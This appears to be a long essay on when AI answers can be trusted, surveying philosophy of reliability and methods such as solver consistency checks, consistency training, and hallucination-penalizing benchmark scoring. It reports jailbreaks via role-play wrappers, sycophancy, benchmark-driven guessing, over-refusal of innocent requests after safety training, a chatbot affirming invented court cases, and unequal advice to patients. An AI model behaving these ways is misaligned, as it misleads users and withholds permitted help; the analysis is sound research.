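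Fei Song objects that if we could trust AI systems, they could betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that being trustworthy doesn't guarantee that anyone may trust you. A prankster could surround an honest woman with evidence that she is a cheat, and people would then be wrong to trust her. They also distinguish two kinds of expectation. You can predict that John will bring sandwiches, but you are entitled to expect it *of* him only if a norm requires it. If betrayal means failing to meet the second kind of expectation, AI systems can betray us, since their functions supply the norms. If betrayal takes more than that, and trust requires the possibility of betrayal, people who say they trust their well-maintained car must be wrong about their own attitude.

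On this account, too many failures count as betrayals. A washing machine that stops halfway through a cycle fails to do what it should, but it would be odd for its owner to feel betrayed by it. She might feel betrayed by the friend who sold it to her. John's promise gives his colleague a claim on him, whereas the machine's function determines what it should do without giving anyone a claim on it. Kelp and Simion are right that people talk about trusting cars, but this may only show that "trust" has a weaker everyday sense.

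J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup also object that YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. They say the moral objection is to how we use the system. Their answer is consistent, but it means that being told an agent is trustworthy tells Ms Lee little unless she knows its function. If pharmacies kept buying an agent because it sold more medicine, selling medicine could become one of its functions.

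### What a good record can justify

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask when people are justified in believing the results of computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. An epidemic simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so nobody could justifiably believe its result if that required checking every step.

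Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They build on the process reliabilism of Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine might produce one good cup by luck, but a good one makes it likely that the next cup will be good too. Their version, computational reliabilism, says that

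if S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified,

where S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. They think much of the theory extends to other uses of computers, and Durán later applied it to some forms of machine learning.

Goldman didn't require people to know that their methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons, and list four sources for them:

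- Verification and validation: Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis: Researchers build several different models and see whether they predict the same thing.
- Track record: They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, since an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

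A pharmacy could use all four. For example, it could compare the agent's verdicts with those of specialists, or run the same cases through several agents. Agreement among the agents would be weaker evidence if developers had trained them on much the same text.

This theory doesn't require the agent to reason well, be consistent or be accountable. Those qualities matter only as far as they make its answers more reliable or help show that the answers are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, and that they can't say where this chain ends.

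### What the user has to be able to assess

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think computational reliabilism is on the right track but assesses the wrong process. A person's belief comes from the machine's output together with her interpretation of it, and the whole process has to be reliable. They discuss a robot that helps the police search places such as suspected bomb laboratories. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but it is currently designed to detect only radiation from solid objects. An officer who didn't know this might take a contaminated laboratory to be safe. Whether a belief based on the map is reliable could therefore depend on what the officer knows about the robot.

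How reliable an answer must be also depends on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt illustrate this with a well-known example from the theory of knowledge. On Friday you go to the bank to make a deposit, see a long queue, remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, and drive home. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, your memory seems good enough for you to know that the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, you ought to check. Some philosophers deny that stakes affect what a person knows, but they can still agree that stakes affect what a person should check.

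Showing that an agent rarely makes mistakes can take a very long track record. If it has made none in *n* independent cases, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand flawless verdicts therefore support an error rate below about one in 1,000, which may be enough for skin creams. If a mistake could kill, the pharmacy might want a rate below one in 100,000. That would take about 300,000 flawless verdicts, or nearly three years at 300 a day.

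A user may also act irresponsibly on a reliable answer. According to *Epistemically Responsible Action* (2014), a person who acts on a claim commits herself to being able to give reasons for thinking she was in a good enough position to do so. How good those reasons must be depends on the situation. A pharmacist who hands over a dangerous drug because an agent approved it, knowing nothing about the agent, fails this standard even if the agent has never been wrong, though Goldman's theory could still count her belief as justified.

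Most patients can't assess an agent in any of these ways, so Schmidt and Blatt conclude that patients need certifiers, institutions that test systems against public standards and are themselves open to scrutiny. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what the developers have done about them. Computational reliabilism therefore requires some transparency, though not an explanation of every output.

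Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that people who get used to correct answers from a reliable system will have less reason to understand the subject themselves. Hila argues that language models pass on information without grasping why it is true. The loss of understanding is a prediction, not a measured effect, but it should concern reliabilists, because if a profession stopped understanding drug interactions, nobody would be left who could check the agent's record.

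### Two lists of requirements

Two papers from 2026 set out what an AI system should offer beyond correct answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, starts with human experts. Nobody can master every subject, so people depend on what others tell them, and a good expert has to be honest as well as knowledgeable. The paper sets three requirements for AI agents.

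The first is competence. An agent has to pass tests of stored facts, keep its knowledge up to date, and separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. The second is falsifiability. Marchal and colleagues argue that engineers can't eliminate every failure, so other people must be able to find those that remain. An agent should set out its evidence and say what would overturn its conclusion. The pharmacy agent would state that its refusal depends on Ms Lee still taking drug A, so the pharmacist would know what to ask her. The third is virtuous behaviour, including truthfulness, humility and a readiness to revise beliefs. People who invite trust should have these virtues, and Marchal and colleagues argue that an agent that reliably behaves the same way serves the same purpose, whatever its inner states.

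There is a good case against relying on track records alone, because compiling one requires somebody who knows the right answers. If agents come to know more than people do in some field, evaluators will have to judge the process instead, asking whether the agent's claims are plausible and testable and whether its reasoning is consistent.

Their views on virtue and falsifiability seem to conflict. If only behaviour matters for virtue, it is unclear why they also require an agent's stated reasoning to be faithful. One answer is that faithful reasons help predict what the agent will do next. They acknowledge that current chains of thought are often unfaithful, and that detailed explanations can make users too confident. Their list is therefore more a target for developers than a description of any existing system.

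Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask what gives a particular user good grounds for relying on a particular answer. They derive their requirements from competence and responsiveness to the audience, which philosophers commonly expect of a trustworthy informant.

Competence includes knowing the limits of one's competence, so it requires humility. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a more cautious first answer wouldn't have been enough if ChatGPT had dropped that caution when the lawyer asked for confirmation.

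The other two requirements follow from responsiveness to the audience. One is access: users can inspect the basis for an answer and challenge it. Magesh and colleagues found that three legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that didn't support them, so a lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed the error.

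The last requirement is resistance to epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by believing them less because of who they are. A test called IatroBench presented 22 clinical situations both as a patient's question and as a physician's. Across five models, the physician's version got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was told to seek professional help. Karnatak and colleagues insist that any such difference in treatment be explicit and justified. The situations involved people for whom the usual referrals had failed or weren't available, which weakens the possible defense that doctors can use the advice more safely.

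They hold that all three conditions are necessary and that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. They argue that a system with any two of them could still have a serious defect. This shows that each condition matters, but not that reliance is always unwarranted without it. They also say that how much of each is required depends on the context, and might be almost nothing for a trivial question. Simion and Kelp would dispute the access condition in particular. Someone refused a mortgage needs to know why so that she can improve her chances, but they think most patients couldn't follow a complicated diagnosis however much the system explained. One way to reconcile these views is to require that a doctor or certifier have access on the patient's behalf.

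Humility can also put users off. AVA-AI, a research assistant for policy professionals, declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10 percent, and users could begin to learn something about the evidence from a refusal.

### Consistent and wrong

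These theories can be tested on four imaginary pharmacy agents. A user has to decide how much to check, just as an agent does. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the share of errors that her check would catch, and *h* the harm an error would do, the check is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *h* > cost of the check.

The first agent draws on a database that wrongly lists A and B as safe together. It reads the entry correctly, reasons well from it, and gives every pharmacist the same answer. Consistent answers can all share the same mistake, and their consistency makes the mistake harder to notice. If the pharmacist checks by rewording the question, *d* is close to 0, so the check is useless however high the stakes.

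This case shows that consistency isn't sufficient for trust, even when combined with good reasoning. It also separates whether an agent is trustworthy from whether a particular answer should be believed. A pharmacist misled about a drug by a respected textbook may still be trustworthy, though nobody should take her word on that drug. Simion and Kelp can say the same of the agent, because they judge a system by how it works in normal conditions, and a database with a false entry arguably isn't normal. If the error came from the agent's own training, it would count against the agent itself. Consistency does make the error easier to fix, because once somebody finds the false entry, a single correction fixes every answer that depends on it.

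### Reliable, except on rare wordings

The second agent is usually right but often contradicts itself when a question contains a double negative. Suppose one question in 200 has a double negative, and the agent gets 40 percent of these wrong and 0.1 percent of the others. It is then wrong about 0.3 percent of the time overall.

For many purposes, people can reasonably rely on an agent that isn't perfectly consistent. Suppose checking an answer is as burdensome as 1 unit of harm and catches 90 percent of errors. If an error about a skin cream does 5 units of harm, checking prevents only about 0.01 units on average, so it isn't worthwhile. If an error about a dangerous drug does 1,000 units of harm, checking prevents 2.7 units on average, so it is worthwhile. A pharmacist can check easily by asking again in plain words. If the two answers conflict, she will know that at least one of them is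 mistaken, a warning she wouldn't get from an agent that is consistently wrong.

But the figure of 0.3 percent is an average over everyone's questions, so it can hide a much higher error rate for some users. A customer writing in her second language might use the awkward wording every time, and the agent would then be wrong on 40 percent of her questions. She is also less likely than the pharmacist to know that rewording would help. The second agent may therefore deserve the pharmacist's reliance but not the customer's, because, as Schmidt and Blatt point out, reliability depends on the user. It would also fail to meet Karnatak and colleagues' demand that a system serve different users equally well.

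### Right for bad reasons, until something changes

For years, a hospital has printed a warning code on every prescription that needs a second look. The third agent has learned to refuse prescriptions with the code and clear the rest, and it ignores which drugs are prescribed. Its last 3,000 verdicts were all correct. Then the hospital switches to software that doesn't print the code, and the agent clears every prescription.

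Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable in *similar* situations, so a reliabilist can fairly say that nothing in the theory implies reliability in different ones. The pharmacist then has to judge whether the new situation is similar, and the prescriptions look much the same to her, with the same drugs and patients. To see that the missing code matters, she would have to know what the agent's answers were based on. Evidence about an agent's reasons is therefore part of the evidence for its reliability, at least outside the conditions in which it built up its record. Falsifiability in Marchal and colleagues' sense would have helped the pharmacist, as long as the agent faithfully reported that it was relying on the code.

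The case doesn't show that good reasoning is always necessary. If the pharmacy knew how the agent worked, and the hospital promised to keep the codes, the agent would be useful as a code reader. The pharmacy could also accept some risk of unnoticed change if mistakes were quickly noticed and easy to fix, since the first few would reveal that something had changed. But if the first mistake could involve a fatal combination of drugs, the pharmacy needs to know beforehand what the agent relies on.

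### Good reasoning with nobody behind it

An anonymous programmer puts the fourth agent online and disappears. The agent reads records carefully, cites its sources accurately, and revises its conclusions when someone shows it a relevant letter. If Sparrow and Flenady are right about the testimony gap, its output is worthless until a person vouches for it. That seems too strong here, as it did for the thermometer in the mountain hut. A pharmacist who follows the agent's argument and looks up its sources doesn't need the programmer to vouch for it. She can adopt the conclusion as her own and give her reasons if a patient's daughter asks.

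Ms Lee, who asks the same agent from home, can't check what it says about drugs. She may have some evidence that it is reliable, such as other users' reports, but nobody has a duty to keep its database current, to warn her if an error is found later, or to compensate her if she falls ill. The absence of the first two duties weakens her grounds for believing its future answers, so it should worry even someone who cares only about the agent's output. The absence of the third increases what she could lose from a wrong answer without making one more likely.

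In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Song proposes that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it, which fits this case well. Marchal and colleagues similarly observe that human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review and to penalties for dishonesty. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. They are right, as the customer with the awkward wording might find, but this shows only that Song's conditions aren't sufficient. Ms Lee could still reasonably ask the anonymous agent which of two hand creams has no perfume in it. Before she relied on its answer to combine A and B, she would need a pharmacist, a certifier or a company to take responsibility for that answer.

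## Can good reasoning and consistency be built into AI systems?

Engineers can make an agent less likely to contradict itself when questions are worded awkwardly. They can compare its answers and correct conflicts before anyone acts on them, or train it to produce fewer conflicts. Other remedies change how people score the agent or what they require of it. Several of these methods improve consistency without making the answers more accurate, and one can make a false answer harder to correct.

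### Checking the answers against one another

A pharmacist who asks a language model five questions about one patient needs answers that can all be true at once. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a system that checks for contradictions between answers as they arrive.

The system stores the premises of a case in logical notation. When a user asks about a statement, the model classifies it as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them or unknown, then translates that answer into the same notation. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" to its negation, and "unknown" to nothing. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, tests the premises together with every commitment so far. If they can't all be true, the solver identifies a group of commitments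 that is enough to produce the conflict, and the model has to propose a revision. The system prefers the revision that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, it changes the latest answer to "unknown".

An agent that kept both premises about Ms Lee but still cleared her for B would fail the check and have to change its answer.

Salla and colleagues tested the method on 390 invented cases on topics such as scheduling, access rights and diagnosis. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, with time shown relative to plain answering.

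| Method | Sets of answers that can all be true | Answers right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 88% | 82% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

Repair improved consistency but brought little benefit to accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning achieved almost the same accuracy without a solver, and voting did slightly better. The other four models in the comparison show the same pattern. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the same model starts from an accuracy of 68 percent in a second, lighter comparison.

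The 94 percent score is also less surprising than it looks, because the procedure revises answers until they pass the kind of test that produces the score. A model could reach 100 percent by answering "unknown" to everything, but Salla and colleagues checked for this and found the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed.

Answers that pass the solver's check could be true, but the premises may not support them. Suppose the records show only that Ms Lee takes A or C. The agent wrongly says they establish that she takes A, and later says she may take B. The solver finds a conflict, so the agent changes its second answer to say she cannot take B. The two answers are now consistent, but the records support neither. A solver could catch this by testing whether the premises also allow the opposite of each answer. But if someone has translated the premises and the question correctly, that test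 answers the question without help from the language model. If the translation is wrong, the consistency check is unreliable too. Reviewers judged about 93 percent of a sample of translated answers to be faithful.

The method also never revises the premises. An agent that had correctly cleared Ms Lee based on her doctors' letter would fail the check against the old entry in her record, and the repair would make its answer wrong. To prevent this, someone has to replace the old entry in the premises with the letter first.

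### Training a model to ignore a cue

Repairing contradictory answers leaves the model unchanged, so the same contradiction can recur. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead trained models to answer the same way whether or not a question came with a cue that should not affect the answer.

The researchers take a plain question with two answer options, such as what 2 + 2 is, and make a second version in which the user mentions that she likes the wrong option. The model answers the plain version, and the researchers train it to give the same answer to the second. The training answers come from the model itself, so nobody has to write them.

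A variant of the method works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations for the two versions of the prompt, over the text that both versions end with. An experiment without any training suggested that this might work. When researchers copied the activations from the plain question into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the version with the cue, the model resisted the wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

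Training Gemma 3 27B on its own answers raised the rate at which it resisted a wrong suggestion from 67.8 to 79.5 percent, and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already more resistant, improved from 86.0 to 89.2 percent, but its exam score slipped from 90.3 to 89.1 percent. The source of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its exam score fell to 66.4 percent.

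Irpan and colleagues also used the method against jailbreaks, which are wrappers such as role-play that get a model to do what it would refuse if asked plainly. Here the side effects were worse. On one set of harmful requests, training on answers cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but Gemini also began to refuse innocent requests that looked suspicious. A pharmacist's question about what dose of a painkiller is fatal would be one such request. On one test of these requests, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. With training on activations, Gemini still answered 95.2 percent of them, but more than half of the attacks still worked. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding innocent requests to the training would lead Gemini to refuse fewer of them, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

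The more serious risk is that the training reinforces the model's answer to the plain question, whether or not it is true. Suppose the agent wrongly answers that drugs A and B are safe to take together. Training would teach it to keep giving that answer and ignore a pharmacist who correctly remarks that she thinks they are dangerous. The agent would be more consistent but just as wrong, and people would have one fewer way to correct it.

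Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model behaving well on the plain prompt, and that it could make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they therefore kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. They also describe an earlier method by Wei and colleagues, which uses questions with known answers and doesn't enforce consistency where the model is mistaken. A developer could filter in the same way but would need known answers, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it doesn't require them.

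Their sycophancy test can't detect this loss because the user's suggestion is always wrong, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get full marks. Even a small model can correct many of its wrong answers after an objection that gives no reasons, so a fair test would include users who are right.

### Making a bad guess cost something

Sometimes an agent has no good answer to give consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Engineers call such confident, plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

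Part of the explanation is the text that models learn from. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model has to learn each birthday separately. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so.

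The benchmarks that developers compete on discourage models from admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* along with each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

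*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Suppose two pharmacy agents face 100 questions. Each would be right 95 percent of the time on 80 of them and 50 percent of the time on the other 20. One agent answers everything and gets 86 right. The other skips the 20 hard questions and gets 76 right. The first agent wins on accuracy alone. But if scoring uses a confidence threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the first agent scores 86 − 3 × 14 = 44 and the second scores 76 − 3 × 4 = 64.

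Stating the threshold lets one agent handle questions with different risks. A pharmacy could set it at 0.5 for questions about hand cream and at 0.99, with a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer, for questions about potentially lethal drugs. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical for a general benchmark to match its penalties to real harms, because those harms depend on the use and the user. This objection applies less to a pharmacy, which knows how it will use the agent.

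The rule also affects consistency, though the paper that proposes it doesn't discuss this. If several claims can't all be true, a coherent reasoner's doubts about them (1 minus its confidence in each) add up to at least 1. If it asserts only claims that it holds with more than 0.75 confidence, each doubt is below 0.25, so any four claims it asserts can all be true together. The guarantee covers up to ten claims at a threshold of 0.9, and up to 1/(1 − *t*) claims at a threshold of *t*. The guarantee fails for real models because their credences are not coherent, so an agent could still be 0.9 confident in both a claim and its negation.

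The 2025 paper argues from theory and a survey of benchmarks. It doesn't report training a model under the new scoring, so how well the incentive would work is an open question. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. It uses the term "open rubric" for tests that state how they penalize errors, and recommends open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks instead of additional specialized tests. The scoring also doesn't assess an agent's reasons. An agent that judged prescriptions by their place in the queue, and knew exactly how often that worked, would still abstain whenever the scoring favored it.

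### Should it matter who is speaking?

Training and scoring change what a model does, and someone has to decide beforehand which influences on it are bad. Irpan and colleagues treat the user's opinion as an irrelevant cue, but when the user is a senior pharmacist, that opinion is evidence. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (January 2026, substantially revised in October), Loi argues that developers should settle such matters openly, in an "epistemic constitution" that sets out how an AI system forms and expresses beliefs.

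Its main example is what the subtitle calls *coherence bias*. A model shows this bias when it marks an argument down because the argument seems out of character for its supposed author. Coherence here means the fit between a speaker and the position people expect her to take, not a relation among beliefs.

Loi found signs of inconsistent reasoning in an exploratory audit. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing at 0.65 when no author was named, but at 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats. The model's explanation was that the position looked inconsistent with her party's usual stance. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. This time the explanation was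 that if even he supported reform, the economic case must be strong. A surprising author therefore counted against one argument and in favour of the other, and the model gave no rule for telling the cases apart. Earlier ratings in a conversation may have influenced later ones, and Loi treats the results only as the source of a hypothesis.

A second study, whose plan Loi registered in advance, put each combination of text and author in a separate request. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument at 0.359 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK and at 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.742 when it came from CODEPINK and at 0.721 when it came from College Republicans. A general preference for Republicans and a difference in quality between the texts cannot explain these ratings, even together, because the preference would have favoured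 Republicans by the same margin on both texts, and the quality difference would have been the same under both names.

The effect of an author's name therefore depends on the text attributed to that author. A mismatch between the text and the author's expected position is plausibly what lowers the rating, and some of the model's written explanations support this reading, but the study didn't vary expected position separately from credibility or expertise. It also included no version without an author, so it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the rating or naming College Republicans raised it. Every effect of this kind was small on GPT-4o.

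Forbidding the model to consider the author at all is an obvious solution, but it works badly for testimony, which is most of what people tell an AI system. A tobacco executive's admission that smoking is harmful, for example, deserves extra weight because it goes against his interests. The approach does suit proofs, which anyone can check line by line. Loi calls it the *Platonic* approach because it assumes a fixed standard of correct reasoning that someone can apply from above.

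Loi prefers a *Liberal* approach, which sets procedures instead of correct results. A norm is acceptable if nobody who wants shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it. Loi derives eight principles from this test, including answering a challenge with reasons, revising for reasons but not under mere pressure, and giving the same judgement when only the framing changes. A model should also separate three assessments: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really said it. The rating for Esken's supposed argument mixed these by treating doubt about whether she wrote it as a defect in the argument.

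The two approaches differ less than their names suggest, because a fixed standard can take account of who is speaking. Suppose the initial probability that B harms patients on A is 0.1. B's manufacturer would publish a warning in 60 percent of cases if the harm were real and in 2 percent if it weren't. A rival company would publish one in 90 percent of cases if the harm were real and in 45 percent if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the probability to about 0.77 if it comes from the manufacturer, but only to about 0.18 if it comes from the rival, so the same rule gives the same words different weights. Loi allows that a sophisticated Platonist could write such rules, but doubts that anybody could specify in advance what every kind of speaker stands to lose by saying every kind of thing. That is a good reason to leave room for judgement about the numbers, but not to give up the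 rule that combines them.

Leaving room for judgement also has a drawback, because two systems following the same norms might, as Loi accepts, weigh a source differently and reach different conclusions. That may be healthy in public debate, but it lets down a pharmacist who gets a yes in one conversation and a no in another about the same letter from the same doctors. Loi also does not settle how to build the principles into a model, or whether current models could follow them.

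### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written down some norms of this kind. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since. Both documents describe how a model should behave, and the companies use them to guide training.

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be calibrated and open about how sure it is and why. It also says the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that drives Claude's behaviour. The Model Spec is more concrete and ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but a model that is 70 percent sure can't use it alone to decide whether to answer. That decision also depends on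 how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which Kalai and colleagues' penalty specifies.

Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence where it leads, to examine convenient conclusions at least as closely as inconvenient ones, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. The Model Spec puts more emphasis on using reliable sources and describing the significant views fairly where people disagree. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question. An agent breaks that rule if it tells one pharmacist yes and another no because one of them used a double negative.

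Both documents cover how a model should handle its mistakes. Anthropic considers honesty about mistakes a standard of good professionals, and wants Claude to take ownership of its own without excessive self-reproach. The Model Spec says that a model that has done something harmful, such as an irreversible deletion, must not deny or hide it. Such honesty helps people repair the damage, but in the PocketOS case, a norm that made the agent check its assumption before acting would have helped much more.

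A written norm describes how a model should behave, but models from both companies still contradict themselves in tests. Writing the norm down lets outsiders hold the company to it. A tester who finds that rewording a question changes the facts in the answer can point to the sentence in the Model Spec that rules this out.

### What "consistently" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act goes further than a company's own document because it legally binds developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

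Consistency in that phrase means steady performance over time. The agent that stumbles over double negatives would perform steadily if it were wrong 0.3 percent of the time every year. Another agent could never contradict itself and still fail Article 15, because it would become less accurate every year as new drugs it knows nothing about reach the market.

A later paragraph of the article comes closer to requiring logical consistency, saying that high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. A lawyer could argue that contradictory answers are inconsistencies in this sense. Even so, the duty is to cope with them, for example through backups and fail-safe plans, rather than to have logically consistent beliefs. A pharmacy agent that passed every conflicting case to a pharmacist might comply very well.

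Developers must also state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specifically require them to report the share of reworded questions that get the same answer, but they may include it, and a pharmacist would find that figure useful. The article leaves the development of benchmarks to the European Commission, working with other bodies.

None of this applies yet. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. If a prescription-checking agent counts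 as a medical device of that kind, its maker has until August 2028 to comply.
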